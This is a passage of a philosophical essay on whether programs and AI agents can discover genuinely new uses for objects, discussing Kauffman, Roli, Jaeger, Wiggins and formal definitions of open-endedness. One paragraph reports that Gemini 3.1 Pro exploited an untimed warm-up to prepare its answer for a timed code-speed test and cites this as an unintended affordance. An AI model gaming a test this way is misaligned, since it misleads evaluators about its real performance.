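A program may be able to find a use for an object even though nobody can list all of the object's uses. Similarly, computer scientists have proved that no program can produce a complete and correct list of the programs that never stop running. But a simple program can recognise many of them, such as a loop that keeps adding 1 and contains no instruction to stop. Any program that lists only never-ending programs will miss at least one. Someone can add the missing one to an improved version, but that version will miss another.

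Roli and colleagues compare their argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic whose proofs a computer can check leaves some true statements unproved. Similarly, every program may miss some uses for objects, even if there is no use that all programs must miss. Roli and colleagues accept that a formal model can always be extended to cover a behaviour it missed, although this process never ends. This supports the claim that every program misses something, which is presumably true of every person too, but not their stronger conclusion that algorithms cannot improvise with whatever is at hand.

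Kauffman and Roli also argue that the uses of an object do not form a mathematical set. Two sets are identical if they have the same members, and nobody can establish this for the uses of two objects. They conclude that numbers, equations and probabilities do not apply to the emergence of new uses. But a set can be well defined even if nobody can list its members, and the set of never-ending programs is an example. They argue more convincingly that nobody has names for future uses because those uses do not exist yet. This may rule out a complete theory of future uses, but a program can look for one use without such a theory.

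The claim that programs only deduce is ambiguous too. Each step of a running program follows from its code, its inputs and any random numbers it draws, but the content of a guess doesn't have to be deduced from the program's existing knowledge. For example, a program can guess that a corner will break a coconut shell, with no evidence for it, and then test the guess.

### Is the space of all programs a limit?

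A coding agent can, in principle, write any program that fits in its computer's memory. Its designers fixed this search space, but it includes every program a person could write for the same computer.

Jorge Luis Borges imagined a similar space in "The Library of Babel", a story about a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages. With 25 symbols and about 1.3 million characters per book, the number of books has roughly 1.8 million digits. The library contains every discovery that anyone could describe in a book of that length. So saying that an author only "selects" a book from this library doesn't rule out anything the author could have written. The practical limit is how hard it is to find a good book among so many useless ones, which is what coverage measures.

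Kauffman and Roli instead use the library to argue that a book differs from a random string of letters because a reader gives it meaning, which depends on the reader's history. If so, we could list in advance every text that an AI system could write and still not be able to list everything those texts could mean or do. Critics can reply that the reader then supplies the novelty. That may be right for a random string, but it is less convincing for a working program or a valid proof, which the system itself has tested.

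Programs provably cannot do some things, such as decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. But nobody has shown that people can do this, or that finding a new use for a screwdriver requires it.

### Possibilities from outside the program

The argument is most convincing for closed simulations. Roli and colleagues discuss Avida, a simulation of evolving digital organisms. These organisms can learn to exploit a "new" food source, but only because the designers made it a potential food source from the start. Such simulations tend to stop becoming more complex after a while.

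An agent that acts in the world, however, can meet a tool, a web page or a person that did not exist when its designers finished their work. *Are Minds Computable?* (2011) discusses this using the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If a Turing machine is "open", meaning it receives inputs while it runs, nobody can define its output in advance, because those inputs are not yet known.

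Jaeger objects that a program perceives the world only through sensors and codes that someone else provided. A camera with a million pixels can only send a million pixel values. But this limits the form of the signal, not what the camera can photograph, which includes machines that haven't been invented yet. Jaeger also points out that an organism grows its own sense organs, while engineers have to build a robot's. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that a robot's sensors can detect only what its designers foresaw.

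Some evidence suggests that agents find uses that designers did not intend. In the test of code speed described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro used an untimed warm-up to prepare its answer for the timed run. This fits Kauffman and Roli's general definition of an affordance, "The use of X to accomplish Y". The test's designers had not provided the warm-up for this purpose, although the trick was old and they had supplied the score that the agent was trying to raise.

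Roli and colleagues also consider a robot that must open coconuts using only an engine block. They accept that random movements could reveal that the block is hard and sharp. But the robot would get no signal of progress until a coconut opened, so it could not determine that this property was useful and that pushing the block to the left was not. Success would depend on "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

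This is the problem, described earlier, of learning from a reward that comes only at the end. Random movements would probably take far too long for a physical robot, but general knowledge about hard edges and brittle shells could greatly shorten the search by making each correct choice much more likely. The example shows that the search can take very long, not that it is impossible. Roli and colleagues would say that a robot with enough knowledge to infer the solution has not discovered anything, but people also know about hard edges and brittle shells before they improvise a nutcracker.

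### Does an agent need its own needs?

Suppose an employer asks a carpenter to open a coconut, and the carpenter opens it on an engine block. The carpenter has found a new use for the block even though the goal came from someone else, so the origin of a goal does not determine whether the solution is new. Defenders of the argument can reply that the carpenter recognises the solution only because they have learned what matters from a lifetime of having needs.

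Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues develop this reply in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They use the term "relevance realization" for the ability to pick out what matters in a situation. They argue that a formal search needs a defined set of options, and that choosing which options to include is itself a search, which needs its own set of options, and so on forever. Because organisms do pick out what matters, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms cannot be doing it by computation alone.

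The regress follows only if an agent has to solve the problem formally at every level. It can instead start with imperfect limits that it did not choose, and revise them when they fail. Jaeger's example is a bacterium with evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins. Training could give a program similar starting points. Jaeger and colleagues object that such rules of thumb help only after an agent has recognised what kind of situation it is in, but evolution or training can also shape that recognition without the agent first solving the problem formally.

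Jaeger and colleagues describe relevance realization as essentially a Darwinian process, in which an organism makes different strategies compete. Programs can run processes of this kind. The researchers accept that a program could imitate parts of relevance realization, but deny that it could capture all of it, because an organism's goals, actions and opportunities continually create one another.

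Jaeger similarly concedes that programs can simulate systems that produce themselves, including systems whose operations rewrite their own rules. But he thinks such a simulation would still not be alive or have goals of its own. This matters a great deal for whether a program can be an agent in the biological sense. It matters less for what a program can discover, because a valid proof is still valid if a simulated mathematician produces it.

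*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that computers cannot match human intelligence, because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that would have to be modelled. One major objection it identifies is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do anything a brain does. Jaeger rejects the step from physical to computable, because a process is not a computation just because it can be simulated. Even if he is right, a sufficiently accurate simulation of an inventor might produce the same inventions.

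### Wiggins: changing the space is also a search

Wiggins's formal account of creativity suggests how a program could leave a conceptual space. It separates the rules that define the space (R), the creator's technique for moving through it (T) and the rules for judging the results (E). The space, C, is part of U, the universe of all possible concepts.

A creator explores by applying T repeatedly while R stays the same. But R and T are written in some language, so a second search can explore other rules that the language can express. The second search succeeds if the new rules lead to at least one new concept that is valuable under E.

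Suppose R defines a nutcracker as a tool with two arms and a hinge. A search over possible rules might drop the arms and hinge and require only a hard edge. The engine block would then belong to the space of nutcrackers, and E could confirm its value by checking whether the nut opens.

A creator's technique can also produce something outside C by accident, which Wiggins calls "aberration". If the result is valuable under E, the creator can revise R to include it. A robot that cracked a coconut by chance could gain a new category this way. But Wiggins would class an accident alone as serendipity, because transformational creativity requires the creator to be in some sense aware of its own rules. An agent that writes down its assumptions and then revises them may meet this condition, depending on what "aware" means.

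The account starts from the axiom that U contains every possible concept, which Kauffman and his co-authors would reject. Kauffman and Roli consider a similar idea as an objection to their own view, that one huge space might contain every path evolution could take. They reply that nobody could define such a space without already knowing which features and laws will matter, and that these change as life evolves. This is a good reason not to treat U as a finished list, but a search only needs a way to produce the next candidate and test it.

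The regress that Jaeger and colleagues describe could also apply here, since searching among rules seems to require further rules. Wiggins leaves open what a third level would mean, but suggests that the first two could share one interpreter, the mechanism that applies the rules. So a program that can rewrite its own rules doesn't obviously need an endless series of levels.

Wiggins explains how a program could move to a new space of solutions, but not how it could change its criteria for judging them. If U contains nothing valuable under E, the designer has to intervene. Wiggins leaves the question of how discoveries might change E to future work.

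### Open-endedness depends on the observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define continuing novelty without asking whether the possibilities existed beforehand. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, texts or policies. An observer studies the first t of them and predicts a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

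- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is an even later artifact T′ for which ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** if t′ is later than t but earlier than T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Novelty requires that there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict, and learnability requires that studying more of the sequence always makes a given artifact easier to predict. A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated random patterns, it fails the learnability condition, because earlier patterns don't help the observer predict the next one.

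Whether a series of outputs counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and entirely familiar to an alien with far more knowledge. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo's successive policies during training as open-ended for human players, who found them surprising but could learn from them, although all of these policies followed the fixed rules of Go. Roli and colleagues attribute surprising moves by chess programs to "simple combinatorics", and would presumably say the same about Go.

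By this definition, even a trivial program can be open-ended. Suppose a program starts at zero and adds or subtracts 1 at random at each step. If the observer has seen the first t steps, the best prediction of the position at a later step T is the position at step t, and the expected squared error is T − t. This error grows as the observer looks further ahead and shrinks as the observer sees more of the sequence, so the program meets both conditions forever, though few people would call it creative. Hughes and colleagues let the observer's measure of error determine what is interesting, so an observer with a more demanding measure could reject this program.

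Tests of novelty also require the observer to choose a measure without knowing anything about the system. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to decide in advance what to examine, although novelty may appear in ways nobody anticipated. Kauffman's concern about possibilities that cannot be listed in advance therefore applies to these tests as well as to programs.

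Hughes and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended for an observer who could model their training data, because such an observer would eventually find nothing surprising in a fixed dataset. They noted that developers get around this limit by retraining models on new data, and that a model might also get around it by continuing to combine the ideas in its context in new ways, if something external checked the results. Today's agents, which use tools and tests, are much closer to the second case.

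### Which premises can evidence test?

Evidence can bear on parts of the argument, but others depend on what counts as "supplied", "its own" or "genuine".

| Claim | Relevant evidence | Question of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can list every use of an object | Whether new uses keep appearing after serious attempts to list them | Whether "every use" has a definite meaning |
| A program finds only what its designers supplied | Whether agents find undocumented uses for objects made after their training | Whether the consequences of supplied rules count as supplied |
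| Finding a new use requires needs of one's own | Whether agents improvise as well as people on the same assigned tasks | Whether a goal acquired in training can be an agent's own |
| A program's results are never genuinely new | Whether the results appear in any earlier record | Whether "genuine" novelty requires an unprestatable process |

Mathematics provides some evidence. Roli and colleagues argued that mathematicians make progress through insights that are not algorithmic, and cited Andrew Wiles's description of his work on Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling through a series of dark rooms. Since then, AI models have proved several famous open conjectures. Either those proofs needed no such insight, or programs can produce it. Jaeger had already listed intricate proofs among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms outperform people. That fits the first option, but it means that insight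 explains less of the progress in mathematics.

Experiments could also show why closed simulations stop producing novelty. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. It kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training, and then its progress began to level off. Larger networks and more varied tasks helped it handle a wider range of environments, which suggests that network size and task variety were at least part of the limit. If much richer environments only delayed the same plateau, the case for a deeper limit would be stronger.

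Roli and colleagues acknowledge that experiments may be unable to distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency. They defend their account mainly by arguing that it explains more about living things, including how they maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason to accept it as a theory of life. But if an imitation could behave exactly like an organism, it could also find the same new uses for a screwdriver, and the remaining disagreement would be about whether to call those uses genuine.
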